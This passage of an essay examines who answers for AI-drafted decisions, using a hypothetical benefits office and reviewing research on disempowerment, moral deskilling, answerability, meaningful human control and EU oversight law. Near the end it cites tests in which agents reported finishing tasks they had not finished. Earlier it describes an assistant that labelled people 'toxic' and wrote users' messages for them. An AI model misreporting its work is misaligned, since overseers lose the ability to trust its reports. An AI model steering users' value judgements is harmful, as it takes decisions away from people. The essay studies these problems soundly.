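Programmers run into a similar problem when they accept code they don't understand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for teams that lose their shared understanding of the software they maintain. It also cites Ahmad's analysis of 621 student diaries, which identified accepting code without understanding it as one way such debt builds up. A benefits office could build up the same kind of debt. If every officer approves drafts unread, a claimant who asks to speak to a colleague or a supervisor could still find nobody able to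 explain how the office treats compensation payments.

### Handing over value judgements

Essay-writing studies test whether people remember a text and feel it is theirs, but most essays don't require a decision about how to treat someone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for moral and personal decisions in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude for their paper *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers.

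The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs about his situation are false, his value judgements aren't authentically his, or his actions don't fit his values. Since they could see only the conversation, they mostly rated the potential for each of these. A conversation had the potential to distort value judgements if the user delegated moral judgements to the assistant, and to distort actions if he let it make or carry out decisions that depended on his values.

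Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe cases of users handing value judgements over to the AI must have been rarer still. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Some of the patterns they found closely resemble the case of the man who asked for help with wording. Assistants called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship, without asking what the users themselves valued. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, often over more than fifty exchanges. The assistant wrote complete messages, with emojis, and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes.

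Some users came to regret messages that the assistant had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The first remark was a complaint that the message didn't express what they valued, so they could evidently still tell the difference, even though the remark could be read as dodging responsibility, like the officer's "The system decided". The second is close to an admission of fault. If anything, the regrets suggest that people had failed to use their judgement on one occasion and still had it afterwards.

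Sharma and colleagues' definition concerns what happens to a person in a particular situation, and they state that it can happen without any loss of capacity. In their example, someone wants to protect a forest from development but is short of time, so he asks an AI to draft his comment to the planners. If the draft misstates his position and he sends it, his action doesn't fit his values, but he is still as able as before to write a better comment.

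The study can't show whether AI made people defer more than they otherwise would have, because it doesn't compare them with people who took the same problems to a friend or an advice column. It also covers consumer conversations, and someone who asks for help with a love letter may behave differently when handling a benefits claim.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who submits ratings could explain it. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train assistants on such ratings may be rewarding them for taking decisions away from people, though some people may simply like to defer.

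Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Kosmyna and colleagues report how willing people were to justify an AI-assisted decision to someone it affected. An officer who sees a refusal as the system's decision might still be willing to explain it, and we can't tell from these results how often this happens.

### Whether moral skill fades with disuse

People who stop making moral judgements may get worse at making them over time. The philosopher Shannon Vallor discussed this worry, known as "moral deskilling", in 2015, well before her work with Vierkant on the vulnerability gap.

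There is some evidence that relying on machines weakens other skills. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way, including in a three-year follow-up. It also cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI assistance in colonoscopies for several months found fewer adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) when they worked without it. *PAUSE* mentions an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT became available, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention.

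Margondai and colleagues call the evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", which seems right. The colonoscopy study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. People with a poor sense of direction may rely on navigation because they need it.

None of these studies measured moral skill, which might decline less because people also practice it outside work. A doctor who stops looking for adenomas at work doesn't look for them at home. The officer, however, still gets plenty of practice weighing other people's claims in ordinary life, such as when he decides whether to tell his sister the truth about her boyfriend or how to divide an inheritance fairly. He might become less aware of what a refusal does to a claimant while remaining perceptive with his family.

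This reassurance is weaker if people also take their private decisions to an AI assistant. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for disempowerment concentrated in the areas, such as relationships, where people would otherwise get this practice. Severe cases are rare, so the finding does not show that the practice is disappearing. But someone who approved drafts all day and asked an assistant what to say to his family in the evening would have little of it left.

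It is also unclear which skill the officer would lose. Knowing that compensation payments are exempt is technical knowledge, which he could recover by reading the rules. Noticing that a large deposit might have an innocent explanation, and that it would be unfair not to check, is closer to a moral skill. A study that counted wrong decisions would not distinguish between the two losses.

People have long worried about new aids to thinking. Margondai and colleagues recall that Plato has Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful. They think AI is different for three reasons. First, AI can take over judgement, whereas writing took over only memory. Second, companies design AI products to keep people using them. Third, many AI systems adapt to their users, which books don't. Only the first reason clearly applies to the benefits office, because the department has no interest in keeping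 officers at their screens and the system needn't adapt to them. It is also the most important reason for moral skill, because the officer has stopped exercising judgement.

A loss of skill may be reversible. Margondai and colleagues accept the long-established finding that people relearn things faster than they first learned them. They worry more about emergencies, when someone has to take over from a machine immediately and has no time to relearn. An officer could take a week to get used to reading files again, but a claimant who needs to pay her rent might not be able to wait that long.

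However, people may not want the skill back. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of how students use generative AI, raises the possibility, but did not establish, that delegating work makes students less able to do it themselves and so more likely to delegate again. It did find that students didn't become more responsible users simply by advancing in their studies or gaining experience with AI. Margondai and colleagues predict that the process could end in what they call preference inversion, where people experience their dependence as a preference.

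An officer who thinks it isn't his place to give reasons may have arrived at something like this, and he would be difficult to detect in an experiment. If researchers switched off the system, handed him a file and asked him to decide it and explain his decision, he might do it very well, but by asking they would have told him that giving reasons was his place. They would learn more from what he tells claimants on what he thinks is an ordinary working day.

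## What keeps a person answerable

An officer who thinks it isn't his place to give reasons could change his position by telling the claimant, "I signed this refusal, so I'll find out what went wrong and ring you on Thursday." Since he left her file unread, he would only be accepting a duty he already had. It is less clear what saying this would change if he had taken every care.

### Regret without fault

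Williams used the case of a careful lorry driver who kills a child to describe a feeling he called "agent-regret". A passer-by can wish the accident had never happened, but the driver regrets it as something he did. He will probably want to do something for the parents, even though nothing could make up for their loss. Friends will rightly tell him he wasn't to blame, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this comfort too readily.

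Agent-regret is a kind of felt responsibility, but it doesn't settle what the driver owes anyone. The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. On his account, the driver isn't responsible for the death at first, but he may be morally required to take responsibility for it. Similarly, someone may have a duty to make a promise, even though the promise doesn't bind him until he makes it.

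Enoch thinks we can take responsibility only for things in the "penumbra" of our agency, meaning things we didn't control but that are closely connected with what we did. The driver can take responsibility for the child's death, but nobody can do so for the movements of the planets.

Suppose another officer read the bank letter and checked the list of exempt payments, but a lawyer had left this compensation scheme off the list, so the officer refused the claim in good faith. On Enoch's view, he might still be wrong to tell the claimant that it had nothing to do with him.

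### Why accepting blame doesn't work

The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that, as a condition of taking her post, a military commander should accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. This "blank check" would make her liable to blame and punishment even for acts she could neither foresee nor prevent.

Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander took every care, her declaration can't make blame fitting, just as people don't come to deserve hatred by announcing that they do. If she was careless, she deserves blame whatever she declared.

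Criminal law allows strict liability, but Kiener points out that such offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on whoever profits most from a dangerous activity. When a robot shoots surrendering soldiers, the offence is serious, and the commander isn't the one who profits most from the war. Letting her decide in each case whether to accept liability would be fairer, but she could then refuse, and the responsibility gap would remain.

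### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener proposes that people involved with an AI system can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, by declaring that they are. They would then owe the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent it from happening again, but they would not become open to blame.

He models this on the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. When someone accepts a promise, she gains authority over what the promiser is obliged to do, because she can hold him to the promise or release him from it. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in having this authority and in being able to give it to others.

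Kiener argues that people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, not merely given one. If the careful officer explains the refusal out of kindness, the claimant can only hope that he will keep looking into it. If he has made himself answerable, she can complain when he doesn't ring on Thursday, or tell him that she has heard enough. This gives her a say in what happens next. The officer also gains a way to help her and to act generously, at some sacrifice to himself.

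This may show only that such a power would be useful, not that anyone has it. Kiener can reply that the same doubt applies to promising, and few people conclude that promises don't bind. But if promises bind, the officer may not need a second power, since he could simply promise to investigate and report back. Kiener's best answer is that someone who apologises for an act accepts responsibility for it, so an officer with no responsibility can only express regret, even if he has promised to apologise.

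The careful officer's involvement probably matters more here than his declaration. Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people who helped develop or use the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or draw attention away from the right people. He also thinks an offer to answer is worth more from someone who was close to the outcome or contributed significantly to it. If Kiener is also right about strict moral answerability, the officer probably has a duty to answer even without a declaration. Making one would still give the claimant one person to ask.

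A declaration of responsibility is more than a gesture if it entitles the victim to demand something and she can get it. A director who "takes full responsibility" at a press conference and then refuses questions has given the victim a reason to complain, but no explanation. An officer who can't access the system's records may sincerely take on a duty that he can't fulfil.

If Kiener is right, volunteering to take responsibility changes who is actually responsible and gives others a good reason to hold the volunteer responsible. His argument is entirely philosophical, so it doesn't show how often people would volunteer or whether volunteering changes how they feel. He admits that perhaps no one will volunteer, and suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. This condition is easier to defend than Champagne and Tonkens's, because the person agrees only to answer for harms, not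 to accept blame for them.

### Sharing responsibility in health care

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies Kiener's idea to medicine but divides the responsibility among several parties. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system that is usually more accurate than him classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

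They think that neither the radiologist nor the developers are to blame for the system's error, and that this leaves four gaps in responsibility. They ask different parties to fill these gaps voluntarily, and call this "shared responsibilization".

| Gap | The responsibility in question | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Predicting where the system will fail and guarding against it | Developers and their companies |
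| Explanatory | Telling the patient how the system reached its conclusion | Clinicians and the hospital |
| Retrospective accountability | Answering for the harm and helping to repair it | Clinicians and the hospital |
| Corrective | Preventing the same error in future | Developers and their companies |

Their main reason is that everyone involved chose to use the system knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways they couldn't explain. They call taking responsibility in such a case "forced supererogation", meaning that it is especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. The radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely errs, that this caused her grave harm, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty to protect her health.

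Dividing the work this way is sensible, because a radiologist can't retrain the system and a programmer doesn't know the patient. But Lang and colleagues argue that gaps arise where nobody can do what is required. If nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion, a hospital can't provide an explanation just by accepting responsibility for one. The hospital can explain why it bought the system, how often the system errs, and why the radiologist deferred to the system. Patients may find those answers useful, but the explanatory gap would remain.

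Lang and colleagues also go further than Kiener by allowing a person to say "it was my fault" without believing it. A patient who heard this from a doctor, and later learned that the doctor had done nothing wrong, might reasonably feel misled. The doctor could instead say "I relied on it, and I owe you an explanation," which is true and enough to make him answerable.

Their proposal would change actual responsibility if such declarations have the moral effect that Kiener claims. A hospital that made it policy would also change assigned responsibility. The paper is theoretical and gives no evidence that patients get better answers or that doctors become more careful.

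### Designing for control

It is easier to answer for a system that was under someone's control before it failed. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza's work on guidance control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adapt its two conditions for people who build systems:

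- **Tracking:** the people and the AI together must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand, both morally and technically, what it can do and what effects it may have.

They compare tracking to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature, but doesn't move if only the humidity changes. One can test the benefits system the same way by asking whether its recommendation would have changed if the claimant's money had been ordinary savings instead of exempt compensation. It would not have changed, so the system failed to track the reason that mattered most. If set to cut spending, the system might respond very well to the manager's wish to spend less, but that would not be enough, because the condition concerns moral reasons, not whatever its controllers want.

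Tracking does not require anyone to steer the system from moment to moment, so *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) counts people as controllers even if they never operate a vehicle. It adds that tracing requires a person to recognise that others may hold her responsible for what the system does. An engineer who understands the software perfectly but thinks its effects on claimants are none of her business would fail this condition.

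Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also recommend linking people's decisions to the system's actions. People should know, when they make a morally significant decision, that they are responsible for it. After a harm, others should be able to find the human decisions that led to it. If the department had kept records of these decisions, an inquiry could have found out within an hour who left the compensation scheme off the list.

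Meeting the two conditions gives someone the knowledge and control that responsibility usually requires, so it affects whether anyone is actually responsible. Good records mainly help people assign responsibility more accurately. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their recommendations by thinking through two cases, automated cars and AI-based hiring. They did not measure whether systems designed this way leave fewer harms that no one answers for.

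### Authority without ability

The officer had the authority to reject any draft, and a department might point to this as proof that he was in control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a stricter rule, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information and time. A driver may have final authority over an automated car, but she can do little with that authority if the car warns her of danger only at the last second, or if her driving has worsened from years without practice. A manager may have final authority over whom to hire but only approve the AI's recommendations.

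According to Buddeberg (2026) in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a human reviewer needs proposals they can understand, knowledge of how the system works, the ability to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and enough time for a proper review. The officer with forty more files to clear probably met all of these conditions except the last.

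The department could restore the balance by giving him more time or holding him responsible for less. Doing neither and then blaming him for the system's errors would be unfair and would make him a moral crumple zone.

It could also offer him pseudo-choices, which give him no practical way to change the outcome. For example, the system might show two drafts that differ only in wording, or make him fill in a half-hour form to reject a refusal. In the experiment with delivery drones, people with two or more available actions felt more responsible for the final crash than people with one, although no action could have prevented it. A department might therefore make its staff feel more responsible without giving them any more control.

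Two options are enough to give an officer a real choice if the officer can tell which is right and act on it without being penalised. Managers could check this by counting how often officers overturn drafts that later prove wrong, and how long it takes them. If nobody ever overturns a draft, the system may be excellent, or officers may have learned that it isn't worth trying.

### Reminding people that they are responsible

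An organisation could take the easier step of telling its staff that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a reminder in their personnel-selection experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

The 93 participants, mostly students, played HR professionals. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard. Kupfer and colleagues planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

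All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law required them to check the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
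|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second task | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first task (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second task (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The reminder seems to have made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly increase checking. The error warning increased checking on some measures. Neither instruction led to significantly better choices.

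The evidence that people felt more responsible is weaker than it looks. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", the European data protection law. Only one group had just read about that law in its instructions, so its members may simply have been more likely to recognise the reason.

The study also can't rule out that the reminder usefully increased checking. People who received it opened about two more detailed pages in the first task than those with basic instructions, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from four fewer to eight more. The reminder could therefore have worked as well as the error warning, which led people to open about seven more pages. The task was also easy, which left little room for better choices. Kupfer and colleagues add that all participants may have felt responsible without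 being told, because they expected the researchers to judge them.

Research suggests that people perform better when they are held responsible for how they decide, but not when they are held responsible only for the result. An officer who knows that his supervisor will ask which documents he read has a reason to read them. If she asks only how many of his decisions proved wrong, he may reasonably trust an AI system that is usually right.

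Kupfer and colleagues also recommend occasionally planting errors in a system used at work and telling people when they miss one. They cite studies in which people who had experienced a system's errors checked it more afterwards. Each week, the benefits office could add to its files a few invented claimants whose claims had been wrongly refused. This would give officers practice in finding errors, whether or not it made them feel more responsible.

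### The duty of human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses the requirements in Article 14 of the Act. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system.

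These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 is mostly about what the person overseeing a system is able to do, so it goes further than a rule that a person must sign each decision. Once it applies, it will change the duties of providers and the organisations using their systems, and whom regulators can hold responsible when they fail. It may not change how officers feel. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people given a responsibility reminder about a similar legal duty did not check significantly more.

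No one can observe the article's effects until it applies. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "able". An officer with a stop button, good training and ninety seconds for each file can override the system in principle, but he barely has time to read a bank letter.

### Overseeing an agent in advance

A person can't practically review every decision when an AI agent takes many small steps by itself. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so if she had to approve each one, she might as well not have it. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, but most of them are with students who need supervision. She would have objected to this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal.

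They argue that she should do much of her oversight before the agent acts, by writing a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She later inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda, and repeats the process. In this case, she might add that students take priority over journalists.

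In the benefits office, a manager could tell an agent to settle simple claims and request missing documents, but never to refuse anyone because of a large deposit until an officer had read the supporting papers. Each month she would look for patterns in the refusals. If many involved people who had received compensation, she would find out why and change the agent's instructions.

Baum and colleagues argue that people's roles give them duties to guard against harm. Someone who deploys an agent fulfils these duties by writing, inspecting and revising the agenda. If harm occurs despite her care, she is strictly answerable for it. She may also deserve blame if she wrote the agenda carelessly or never looked at the results. If the agent ignored a reasonable agenda, the agent's provider is answerable too.

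This account concerns actual responsibility, and Baum and colleagues support it with philosophical argument, not trials. A written agenda would also help others assign responsibility, because they could compare what she asked for with what the agent did. It is less likely to make her feel responsible, because she would see claimants mainly as patterns in a monthly review. That distance might open the vulnerability gap that Vallor and Vierkant describe.

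Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could do all this for show, with neat agendas and inspection records that change nothing. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a manager who read only an agent's own reports might miss its failures. If a high-risk agent can't meet their conditions, they think organisations should postpone using it.

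Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, but in the benefits office a lawyer would list the exemptions, a manager would set the purposes and officers would handle the difficult claims. Each could answer for a part, but the claimant would still need someone to answer for the whole decision. The department could follow Kiener's suggestion and make taking on that responsibility a condition of one named job, provided that whoever held the job could read the files, reverse a refusal and stop the agent.
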